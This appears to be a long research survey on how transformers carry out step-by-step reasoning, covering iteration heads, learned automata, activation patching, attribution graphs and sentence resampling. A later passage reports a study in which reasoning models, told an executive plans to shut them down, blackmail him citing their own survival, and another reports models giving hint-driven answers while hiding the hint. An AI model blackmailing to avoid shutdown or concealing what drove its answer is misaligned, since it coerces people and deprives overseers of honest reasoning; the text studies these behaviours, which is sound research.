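Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers on three tasks. In each, the model reads inputs $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and writes states $s_1, \dots, s_L$, starting from $s_0 = 0$.

| Task | Inputs | Update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Binary copy | 0 or 1 | $s_t = x_t$ |
| Parity | 0 or 1 | $s_t = s_{t-1} + x_t$, modulo 2 |
| Polynomial iteration | 0 to 10 | $s_t = s_{t-1} \cdot x_t + 1$, modulo 11 |

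In the polynomial task, the states depend on the order of the inputs. The inputs 2 then 3 give the states 1 then 4, while 3 then 2 give 1 then 3.

The text begins with a token that names the task, at position 0. The inputs are at positions 1 to $L$, an end-of-input marker is at position $L+1$, and the states follow. When the model has to write $s_t$, the newest token is $s_{t-1}$, at position $L+t$. Its vector is already in the residual stream at the position that produces the next token, so the model doesn't have to search for the state. The next input is $L$ places further back, and $L$ differs from list to list. Cabannes and colleagues worked out how two layers with one attention head each can find it:

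1. The head in layer 1 attends to the end-of-input marker and copies the marker's position, $L+1$.
2. The feed-forward layer subtracts this from the current position: $(L+t) - (L+1) + 1 = t$.
3. The head in layer 2 uses $t$ to form its query, which matches the key at position $t$, and copies the input $x_t$.
4. The second feed-forward layer computes $F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, and the model writes the result as the next token.

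They call this mechanism an iteration head, although it uses a head in each of two layers. Only the last operation depends on the task. In the original design, the heads attend to the marker and the input, and the previous state arrives through the residual stream. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, instead describes iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier output.

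For the parity of 10110, the bits are at positions 1 to 5 and the marker is at position 6. The head in layer 1 attends to position 6 at every step. The rest of the work goes as follows:

| Step | Newest token | Its position | Subtraction | Layer 2 attends to | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker (counts as state 0) | 6 | 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 | position 1, which holds 1 | 1 |
| 2 | state 1 | 7 | 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 | position 2, which holds 0 | 1 |
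| 3 | state 1 | 8 | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | position 3, which holds 1 | 0 |
| 4 | state 0 | 9 | 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 | position 4, which holds 1 | 1 |
| 5 | state 1 | 10 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | position 5, which holds 0 | 1 |

The last state is 1, which is right because the string has three ones. At step 4, the model no longer needs the first three bits, because the state 0 already records that they contain an even number of ones. After step 5, the same subtraction gives 6, the position of the marker, which the model could use as a signal to stop.

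### What the small models learned

This design is theoretical, and training could have found a different solution. Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer models on lists of up to 32 inputs and looked at which positions the heads attended to. On parity and copying, the first head attended almost entirely to the marker, and the second head's attention moved one input position further with each generated token. For lists of the same length, this pattern hardly varied with the values of the bits, so the second head works like a counter.

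They then forced the heads' attention weights to follow the ideal pattern and blocked all other attention, and accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed the first head's attention to the marker, or the second head's attention to $x_t$, accuracy fell to near chance. This is good evidence that these models relied on the mechanism.

Other models solved the tasks differently. The subtraction is harder to learn with shorter vectors, and in one model with shorter vectors, the second head attended only to every other input position. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the first layer had copied each input to the neighbouring position, so one position supplied two inputs. A single-layer model also learned to write correct parity chains, and it must have done so without the two-layer mechanism. So even if one model has an iteration head, another model may not have one for the same task.

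Because only the update rule depends on the task, a model should be able to keep the rest when it learns a new task. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training a model on copying, then retraining only its second feed-forward layer on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. In another test, they trained all the weights on the polynomial task for 200 passes, then switched to parity. The model learned parity in fewer than 30 more passes, while models trained on parity alone took about 1,000. The researchers think parity is slow to learn because it has many possible solutions, which pull the weights in different directions during training. The polynomial task has fewer solutions because the order of the inputs matters.

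They also suggest that training on code and mathematical text could give large language models reusable circuits for multi-step reasoning in the same way. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from models with one or two layers.

### The update as a table

Parity has two states and two inputs, so its update rule has only four cases. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied rules with 3,600. They used three groups, each with 60 elements, and every element can serve as a state or as an input:

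- $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is addition that starts again from 0 at 60, like the minutes on a clock.
- $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ combines the 12 rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps with addition modulo 5.
- $A_5$ consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, which is half of the arrangements in the cups problem. Tracking them is as hard for a single pass as tracking all 120.

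A model similar to GPT-2 read inputs $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and wrote the states $q_1, \dots, q_n$. It learned all three groups almost perfectly, while looped transformers and transformers with extra "pause" tokens failed on longer sequences.

A model could get these results without using the states it had written, for example by recognising patterns in the inputs. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues divided the inputs into subsets and drew each training sequence from a single subset, then tested the model on sequences that mixed inputs from all the subsets. The model still did perfectly, which suggests that it learned the individual updates rather than patterns across whole input sequences. This rules out some shortcuts but not all, so they also looked inside the model.

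Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts with different answers, copies the output of one component from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. On $A_5$, the parts of the model that mattered most at every step were the first feed-forward layer at the position of the current input $m_i$ and the last few feed-forward layers at the position of the newest state $q_{i-1}$. Patching individual attention heads had little effect, possibly because several heads share the work. Some head must still carry $m_i$ to the position of $q_{i-1}$, since only attention moves information between positions, and they did find heads that do this.

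The late feed-forward layers compute the new state. Exactly 60 of the 3,600 combinations of input and previous state lead to any given state. In $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, for example, 3 + 7 and 50 + 20 both lead to 10. Zhang and colleagues found that many neurons became active mainly on the combinations that lead to one particular state and raised the score of that state's token. The researchers could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the one before that. In the last layer, 15.5% of the neurons matched their state's 60 combinations exactly.

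They also compared the sets of active neurons, $N_1$ and $N_2$, on pairs of prompts:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}$$

The overlap averaged close to 1 when two prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the finite automaton for the task. More precisely, the model's weights contain the automaton's transition table, and the text contains its current state.

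### Missing states, wrong states and longer lists

Real chains of thought often leave out steps. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences in which some of the intermediate states were missing at random, then used probes to find the next state and the two after it in the vectors at the last position. The later states appeared in deeper layers. A single pass can therefore compute up to three rounds of this loop, one after another, if training rewards it. The probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses all of it.

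The model still predicted the next state almost perfectly when an older state in the text was wrong, because it mostly used the newest one. When the newest state was wrong, the model's accuracy fell to 0.017, about 1 in 60.

A correct update rule should produce that low figure. In a group, the same input never takes two different states to the same next state, so a model that correctly applies the rule to a wrong state always gets a wrong answer. The result is strong evidence that these models use the written token as their state.

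Training on sequences with wrong states raised the accuracy after a wrong newest state from 0.017 to 0.896, and the probes then found the correct next state in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model retrieves the true state from vectors at an earlier position, where a previous pass had computed it. The model might also recompute the true state from an older one, as the models trained with missing steps can. In both cases, the newest token is no longer the only source of the state. The automaton is robust to a wrong newest state only after such training, although Pan and colleagues describe it as highly robust to noisy steps.

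Longer lists were a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without position encodings on lists of up to 20 inputs and measured how often it got the whole sequence of states right. An LSTM got every sequence right at all these lengths.

| List length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with chain of thought | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

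The update table is the same for the 25th input as for the fifth, so the model probably fails to find the right input. In an ordinary program, a loop body that works for 20 rounds usually also works for 30, because the code that fetches the next item doesn't depend on the length of the list. Training didn't guarantee that this model's way of finding the next input would also work on longer lists.

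### Changing a written value

In a program, changing the value of a variable changes every later calculation that uses it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether the numbers in a chain of thought behave the same way. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on two tasks with a fixed format for the working.

One task was multiplying multi-digit numbers. The model wrote a line for each pair of digits, such as "7\*2=14, digit 4, carry 1", then added up the partial products. The other task was to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For each cell, the model wrote the largest sum of any path to that cell, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the sums above it and to its left. If the top row of the grid starts with 15 and 5, and the next row with 41 and 61,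 the sums are 15 and 20 in the top row and 56 and 117 in the next.

The model solved multiplication problems almost perfectly using this working, but without it had trouble with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced one value in the working with a random number, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted a run as successful if the final answer matched what the standard method would give from the altered value. In 8493 × 7, for example, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4, which should make the next digit of the result 7, because 9 × 7 + 4 = 67. The model wrote 59471 instead of the true product, 59451.

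Of 9,999 multiplication runs, 7,383 (74%) succeeded. The largest group of failures, 1,291 runs, came from shortcuts. For example, changing a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1000 changed the next digit accordingly, but the model still gave 7967000 as the partial product. It had apparently learned to copy a number that is multiplied by 1, without using the digits it had just worked out. In another 767 runs, the model added the partial products incorrectly, and in 496, a partial product did not match the digits the model had worked out for it.

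The success rate was higher for the grid task, but that task is a weaker test. A path through a 4 × 4 grid crosses only 7 of the 16 cells, so changing a sum elsewhere often leaves the final answer the same. A model that ignored such a change would still count as successful. The multiplication results are more informative because they show that the model uses most of the values it writes, but that a correct-looking line of working can have no effect on the number below it.

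The wording around the values mattered much less. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "digit" and "carry" from the training examples, leaving lines like "7\*2 4 1", and a model trained on these did at least as well as before. They also replaced each digit calculation with a single vector that held the digit and the carry, and accuracy on multiplication barely changed. Because each format had its own trained model, these experiments show that a model can learn to work with bare values, but a model trained on full sentences may still use the words.

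In the grid task, Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring sums in a 5 × 5 grid so that the model wrote 9 vectors instead of 25. One pass then had to do up to three times as many comparisons and additions. The model could still produce one- and two-digit sums, but its accuracy on larger sums fell to nearly zero. Linear probes could read the next value only from about layer 20 onwards, with or without the merging, so few layers remained for extra work. How many rounds fit into one pass therefore depends on how hard each round is. Zhang and colleagues' model could look ahead by up to three group elements, but Zhu and colleagues' model could not do the equivalent with sums of three or more digits.

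### Evidence from larger pretrained models

The models discussed so far learned from data that had exactly one correct next state at each step. Zhu and colleagues' model started as an ordinary language model, but they then trained it on about 90,000 worked problems for most problem sizes. These results don't establish that a general-purpose model uses the same mechanisms when it reasons in ordinary sentences.

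Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, came closer by studying four pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without training them further. They gave each model facts, rules and several solved examples in a compact notation. A typical step looks like this:

```
KB = {A, K, F}
=> F(KB['A'], Rule4) => 'D'
```

The first line is the state, which lists what the model has established so far. The second line applies rule 4 to fact A and derives D. The models assigned high probabilities to most tokens in the correct solutions. They were uncertain mainly when choosing a fact, choosing a rule, or ending the list of facts for the step, so the solution can branch at these points.

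To find the attention heads behind these choices, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed in one fact or one rule and patched heads from one run into the other. Heads that read the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers. Heads in the middle layers matched the conditions of rules against the established facts, and deeper heads selected a fact and a rule. In Llama, for example, heads in layers 11 and 12 passed information about a rule's condition to a head in layer 19. Patching one head in Llama raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

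They also found heads that carried the search strategy. The model had to choose a different next fact depending on whether the solved examples explored the possibilities level by level or followed one line of deduction to its end. This choice is more complicated than moving one place along a list, and the model had only the examples in the prompt to learn it from.

When Nguyen and colleagues switched off the most important heads for all three choices, about 3% of all heads, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Switching off a random 3% lowered it much less. The effect also appeared on two published logic tests in the same notation. But performance on a general knowledge test also fell more than it did with random heads, so the heads aren't used only for deduction. Even with every head on, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of steps right and Llama about 50%. The study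 covered only attention, although in Zhang and colleagues' small models the feed-forward layers did most of the updating.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds specialised heads and distinct processing stages in pretrained models, but leaves open whether models are organised the same way when they write out their intermediate steps.

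The evidence is less specific for chains of thought in ordinary language. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one, at the point where the model was about to answer. No single head had a meaningful effect, but a combination of heads made the model's predictions more like those with a chain of thought. The model answered 21 problems correctly with a chain of thought. Switching off the best-scoring combination of heads reduced this to 0, while switching off a random set reduced it to 12.

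Removing these heads doesn't isolate the update, because they were also needed for plain sums such as 14 + 312. Without them, the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces its answer, or confused the problem with the solved example in the prompt. Removing a set of heads that Dura and colleagues had selected using random vectors also cut the score to 4, so some of the damage may come from removing heads that are important for almost everything.

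Larger models may make more use of what they have written. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared attention to real chains of thought with attention to shuffled ones, to separate attention that depends on the content from attention that part of the text receives regardless. The difference was 0 to 6 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B and 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B. These results are only suggestive, because the study used 50 problems per task and chose its cut-off from the same data. Attention to a step also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

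*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest models in this group of studies, with up to 70 billion parameters, but its analysis is the coarsest. It found that models scored better on school mathematics when their text followed the expected pattern of quantities, operation, result and answer, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 across models. These correlations don't show which components carry out a step, or whether following the pattern causes the better scores.

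*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes research that linked particular heads to checking and backtracking. It also reports a warning that many supposed "reasoning features" may respond only to the words that typically appear in a chain of thought. Group elements and digits largely avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the correct state at every step.

A pretrained model may also take several routes to the same token. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2024 study of Llama-2 by Dutta and colleagues found attention heads that carry information between related items in the current step, much as a loop body would need to do. The study also found that the model worked toward an answer both directly from the question and through the written steps, and that these parallel computations merged only in later layers.

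## What the analysis of a single forward pass misses

Most methods for looking inside language models explain one output token at a time. When researchers apply them to a chain of thought, they treat all the earlier tokens as given, even though the model wrote many of those tokens itself. Suppose a model works out (3 + 4) × 2 − 5 in three lines:

```
3 + 4 = 7
7 × 2 = 14
14 − 5 = 9
```

An attribution graph is one way to explain the 9. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a common way to build one, called circuit tracing. Researchers replace the model's feed-forward layers with a trained approximation that splits their activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They run this replacement on the text up to the last equals sign. Then they calculate how much each token contributed to each active feature, and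 how much each feature contributed to later features and to the scores of candidate next tokens.

For the last line, the graph might show features for 14 and 5 feeding a feature for their difference, which raises the score of "9". The graph can include features at earlier positions, but it treats every written token as an input, just like the numbers in the question, so it doesn't show why the model wrote 14. It also doesn't show what would have followed if the model had written 15. The model might then have written 10, still have written 9, or have written "Wait".

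*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step, tracing back from the scores at the end of that step. In the example, another graph would connect 14 to 7 and 2. Together, the graphs explain more of the run, but the text before each step is still a fixed input to that step's graph.

Activation patching also depends on the two prompts that the researchers choose. When Dura and colleagues copied head outputs from a chain of thought about a different problem, the model's predictions still became more like those with a chain of thought, but less so than when the outputs came from the same problem. The heads therefore seem to carry some information that is useful for many problems and some that is specific to one.

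### One graph for the whole run

We can represent the whole run in one graph by unrolling the decoding loop and linking the scores from each pass to the token they produced. The result is a large acyclic graph from the question to the final 9. It contains every operation in the run, including those that produced 14, and the random draws can be inputs. The graph is complete, but it is difficult to use.

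Many attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when some value changes very slightly. A slight change in the scores that led to the token 14 usually doesn't change the token. A larger change can lead to a different token, and then the whole continuation may be different. The gradient through the choice of a token is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when everything that follows depends on that choice.

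*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) avoids this with the policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. If $R$ is the score of a finished run, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla \log p(\text{run})\big]$$

The right-hand side differentiates the probability of the run, which changes smoothly, rather than the tokens, which change in discrete steps. This lets the method estimate how much each internal component contributes to the outcome without generating new rollouts for every altered component, which would take too much compute for long chains of thought.

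The unrolled graph also grows quickly. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied responses averaging 4,208 tokens from a model with 1,920 attention heads. Each head links every token to itself and to all earlier tokens, which makes about 8.9 million links per head and 17 billion in total, not counting the feed-forward layers.

Even if someone could read such a graph, it would describe only one run. It is an execution trace, like the record of the five-line program running on 8, which never reaches the code for odd numbers. If a chain of thought has ten points at which the model could continue in two ways, the graph covers one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible traces.

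People who analyse binaries by running them call this the coverage problem. Covering every branch takes fewer runs than covering every combination of branches. If every run has the same ten two-way forks, two runs that take opposite branches at each fork will cover all twenty branches, but they can still miss an error that occurs only when the model goes left at the third fork and right at the eighth. Rare branches are also easy to miss. If the model takes a branch once in a thousand runs, 100 rollouts have about a 90% chance of missing it.

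An analyst studying a binary can also read the machine code of branches that no test run has reached. A language model's weights are available too, but they resemble the interpreter more than the program it runs. Researchers have no comparable way to list all the loops and branches that a large model could produce.

### Following influence through generated tokens

Some methods analyse only a single run but trace influence through the tokens the model generated. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise earlier methods for relating each generated token only to the prompt. In the example, the 9 depends directly on the 14 and the 5. Of those two, only the 5 is in the question, so the earlier methods would attribute little or none of the 9 to the 3, the 4 and the 2.

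Walker and Ewetz also call their diagram an attribution graph, but its nodes are whole tokens or sentences, not internal features. Links run from earlier tokens to later generated ones, and the weights of the links into each generated token add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these direct weights, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

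Suppose each result in the example depends equally on the two numbers used to compute it. Half the weight of the 9 then goes to the 5 and half to the 14. The 14's half splits evenly between the 2 and the 7, and the 7's quarter splits evenly between the 3 and the 4. This leaves the 5 with 50%, the 2 with 25%, and the 3 and the 4 with 12.5% each. On four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this approach improved existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average.

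The calculation treats influence as linear and sets negative influences to zero, so a sentence that made the answer less likely doesn't count. Walker and Ewetz defend removing negative values by noting that they can change sign or cancel out along a path. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs. It masks parts of the context and measures how the probability of a fixed response changes, so a word can count for or against the response.

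Other methods differ in how far back they trace. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlashTrace follows influence through generated tokens for a limited number of steps, while the paper's own method combines many direct and indirect paths in one calculation. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an answer back recursively through the turns of a conversation. With recursion, more than 50% of the correct source turns received a score at every distance from the answer, while without it, fewer than 20% did at a distance of two links.

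The recursion also helped a scorer that only compared texts, without looking inside the model. The share of correct sources it found rose from 58.5% to 80.7% on one dataset and from 39.8% to 76.5% on another. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding a plausible source in the conversation, whether or not the model used it. All these methods explain a finished response, so none of them shows what the model would have written after a different number.

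### Resampling one sentence at a time

Researchers have to generate more text to find out what would have followed. Bogdan and colleagues did this sentence by sentence and also took two measurements inside the model. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response. The responses averaged 144 sentences, which GPT-4o sorted into categories such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating and expressing doubt.

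For each sentence, they compared 100 rollouts that kept it with 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place and continued from there. Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, so the comparison doesn't test whether the old one mattered. The team therefore used only the replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a model that measures the similarity of sentences. If $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ its replacement, the importance of $S_i$ is the distance between the two distributions of final answers:

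$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the answer in rollouts that keep $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer in rollouts that replace it. A full analysis of an average response takes about 14,400 rollouts, or roughly 30 million tokens if each rollout is about as long as the text it replaces.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the greatest importance. When the team interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations seemed to matter most. The two results are compatible. In a long multiplication, for example, nearly every rollout would contain a certain calculation, but a forced answer may be wrong until the model has written it. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results.

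The same rollouts show how one sentence affects later ones. In one problem, the model had to compare the number of 4s and 8s in a book's page numbers. After a subtraction, it wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through each step again, so it acted much like the condition that starts another round of a loop.

Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences thought anchors. In their main example, a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits. The share of rollouts with the correct answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number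 to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately didn't reveal this turning point.

Some replacements the model wrote for sentence 13, such as a proposal to convert the number "step by step", also led to the right answer. One that began by writing the first digit as 0110 led to a wrong answer. In the original response, the model calculated 419,430, found that this lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, and concluded that it has 19 bits. It then noticed the conflict with 20, repeated the calculation, and considered whether leading zeros count.

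### Looking inside the model for the same sentences

The team also used attention weights to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they measured how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four sentences later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). These heads attended mostly to plans, doubts and checks.

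Switching off receiver heads hurt the model's performance, but only when many were off. The model solved 64.1% of 32 problems with all its heads on. With 512 receiver heads off, more than a quarter of all its heads, it solved 27.7%. It solved 37.3% when the team instead switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers, though this group included some receiver heads from layers where they were the majority. With 256 heads off, the model solved 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the comparison group, a difference too small to mean much. The results suggest that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but not that they form a separate mechanism for reasoning.

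The third method blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the base-16 example, blocking sentence 12, the first to express doubt about the answer of 20, affected sentence 43, which gives 19 as the new result. Blocking sentence 43 affected sentence 65, which contains a question about why the answers differ. Bogdan and colleagues describe this sequence of proposal, conflict and resolution as a tentative circuit in the chain of thought.

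Bogdan and colleagues describe the response as tidier than it was. They treat sentence 66, about leading zeros, as the resolution, but the question of which answer was correct was still open in sentence 71. The results of blocking attention and resampling also agree only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different effects and the rollouts are noisy, but it is too low for one method to replace the other.

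They also note that receiver scores depend partly on where a sentence stands in the text, and that blocking attention gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. They add that a sentence may look unimportant because the model can reach the same result in several ways, or because it repeats the idea a few lines later.

### Ideas that return after removal

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this last problem by repeating the intervention. They resample a sentence, and if its content reappears later, they resample it there too. A sentence's resilience is the number of interventions needed before its content stops reappearing. They then measure the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the content never reappears.

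They tested four reasoning models on a fictional scenario in which the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. From each model, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences in which the model gave its own survival as a reason were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Removing them barely changed the outcome, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the categories.

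This is evidence that the stated motive did not drive the behaviour in that scenario. Macar and colleagues present it as a null finding and add that a model's internal vectors could represent a motive that its text doesn't show. Their stricter measure may also introduce a bias, because rollouts that never mention an idea again are not a random sample and may have diverged from the others for unrelated reasons.

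The team also compared ways of inserting a new sentence, such as one expressing doubt about the plan. An insertion is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the sentence at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They made on-policy insertions by sampling many continuations and keeping those with the desired meaning, and off-policy ones by writing sentences by hand or taking them from other responses.

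Off-policy sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while some on-policy sentences eliminated it. The two kinds differed less in how they affected the text right after the insertion. The model ignored 11% of on-policy sentences and 25–28% of off-policy ones, but it changed its plan after 67% of on-policy sentences and 62–65% of off-policy ones. An off-policy sentence can change the next few words without changing the decision, because the model soon returns to its earlier plan. Someone who tested only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the chain of thought has no influence.

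### Merging traces into a graph with loops

Resampling produces a tree of texts whose branches never rejoin, so the tree contains no loops. To recover something like a control-flow graph, an analyst has to decide which points in different texts count as the same state.

Two points are the same state if every possible continuation has the same probability from both. The Collatz sequences 6, 3, 10, 5 and 20, 10, 5 both continue with 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so an analyst could merge them at 5. But if the model must also report the number of rounds, they are in different states at 5, because the first took three rounds to get there and the second took two.

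Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used a simpler rule. They studied language models that act as agents, carrying out tasks by calling tools, and reduced each run to a list of actions. They combined the runs into a tree, then merged all points that followed the same action. For example, the run "user, search, edit, search, execute" has two separate "search" nodes in the tree. Merging them creates a loop, because "search" leads to "edit" and "edit" leads back to "search".

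The resulting graphs had only 7 to 43 states on twelve datasets. The rule creates one state for each kind of action plus a starting state, so the graphs' small size does not show that the agents behave simply. The graphs do capture regularities in the order of actions. They could replay nearly all new runs but rejected at least 99.9% of runs with the actions shuffled, and features based on them helped predict which runs would fail. They could not represent an agent that gives up after three failed searches, because a state records only the latest action.

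Cho and colleagues also calculated how many runs are enough to see every transition from one action to the next. If there are $r$ transitions, each occurring in at least a fraction $p$ of runs, then the chance of missing any of them is at most $\delta$ after

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p} \ln \frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, a minimum frequency of 1% and a 5% risk, this gives 693 runs. The number is manageable because the formula counts pairs of consecutive actions, not whole paths. Cho and colleagues stress that their graph describes the observed runs and is not the process that generated them. Gold proved in 1967 that observed examples alone cannot, in general, identify that process.

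Chains of thought are harder to merge because they have no fixed list of actions. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) merges steps that repeat or closely rephrase each other, and its graphs can contain cycles where the model returns to an earlier result. About 11% of the steps were part of such a repetition. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines several responses to the same question but keeps similar steps from one response apart and removes any cycles, so whether a loop appears in the graph can depend on the analyst's rules as much as on the model.

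Internal vectors could be a better basis than wording for merging reasoning steps. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) describes how Minegishi and colleagues group steps by their vectors. According to the paper, many token sequences correspond to one concept and this correspondence shifts during training, so an analyst cannot reliably track a node across versions of a model.

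### Changing the text or changing the cache

A graph of sentences leaves out what the cached keys and values carry from step to step. To help separate the influence of the written tokens from that of the cached vectors, an analyst can change the text and let the model recompute everything after the change. If the 14 in the example becomes 15 and the model then writes 10, it has used the written number.

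Alternatively, the analyst can keep the text and replace cached vectors. Suppose the model also solves (3 + 4) × 2 − 6. The first two lines of its working are the same, but the vectors at those lines could contain information about the final subtraction. The analyst copies them into the run for (3 + 4) × 2 − 5, without changing the question or its vectors. If the model now answers 8, the copied vectors carried information that the two lines of text do not contain. If it still answers 9, it probably took the 5 from the question.

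The text normally determines the cache, so swapping vectors creates a combination that would never occur in an ordinary run. A negative result is also hard to interpret. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) changed the cached vectors of a single prompt field that the model's decision depended on. Without a chain of thought, this had no effect on the decision, because vectors at later positions already held conclusions drawn from the old value. Recomputing those positions or adding a correction to the text led to the new decision. When the model wrote a chain of thought, changing the field alone was enough, because the model read the field again.

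*SCIT* (2026) swapped cached vectors in two small models that pass continuous vectors between steps instead of written tokens. Copying cached values from a run with a different answer produced that answer 97.8% of the time in one model and 63.6% in the other. Also replacing the current hidden state raised the second model's rate to 99.2%. Models with similar designs can therefore differ in how much information the cache holds.

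Macar and colleagues tested whether the written chain of thought can carry a hint's influence to the answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 responses that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

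The hint and its cached vectors were gone, so this effect must have come through the written sentences. Some increase was expected, because the team had chosen chains that ended in the hinted answer. The gradual rise is more informative, since it suggests that the hint influenced many small choices in the chain.

### When an edit changes how the model works

Changing 14 to 15 has another weakness. If the model still answers 9, it may never have used the written 14, or it may have used it in the original run but detected that 15 was wrong. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) presents experiments designed to tell these explanations apart.

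They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in small steps, such as 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644 and 644 + 3 = 647. They put 256 of these chains into a standard format, changed one digit in the working and checked the next result. On average, the model gave the result that followed from the changed digit only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Zhu and colleagues' multiplication model followed such changes more often, but it needed its working for larger problems. gpt-oss-20b may be able to do these additions without any working.

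Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after a change. Of the 60 responses they read, 44 explicitly corrected the error, two carried it through to the end, and 14 reached the right answer without mentioning it, sometimes indirectly. One response inserted 252 + 500 − 325, which happens to equal the correct sum.

Next, they focused on the second addition and made the change inside the network, one layer at a time. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies, so a change can take effect if it is made after this check but before the model computes the result.

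In their most informative experiment, they changed the text as before but forced the model to use attention patterns from other additions that contained no error.

| Attention patterns | Results that followed the changed digit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs with an error | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs without an error | 73.3% |

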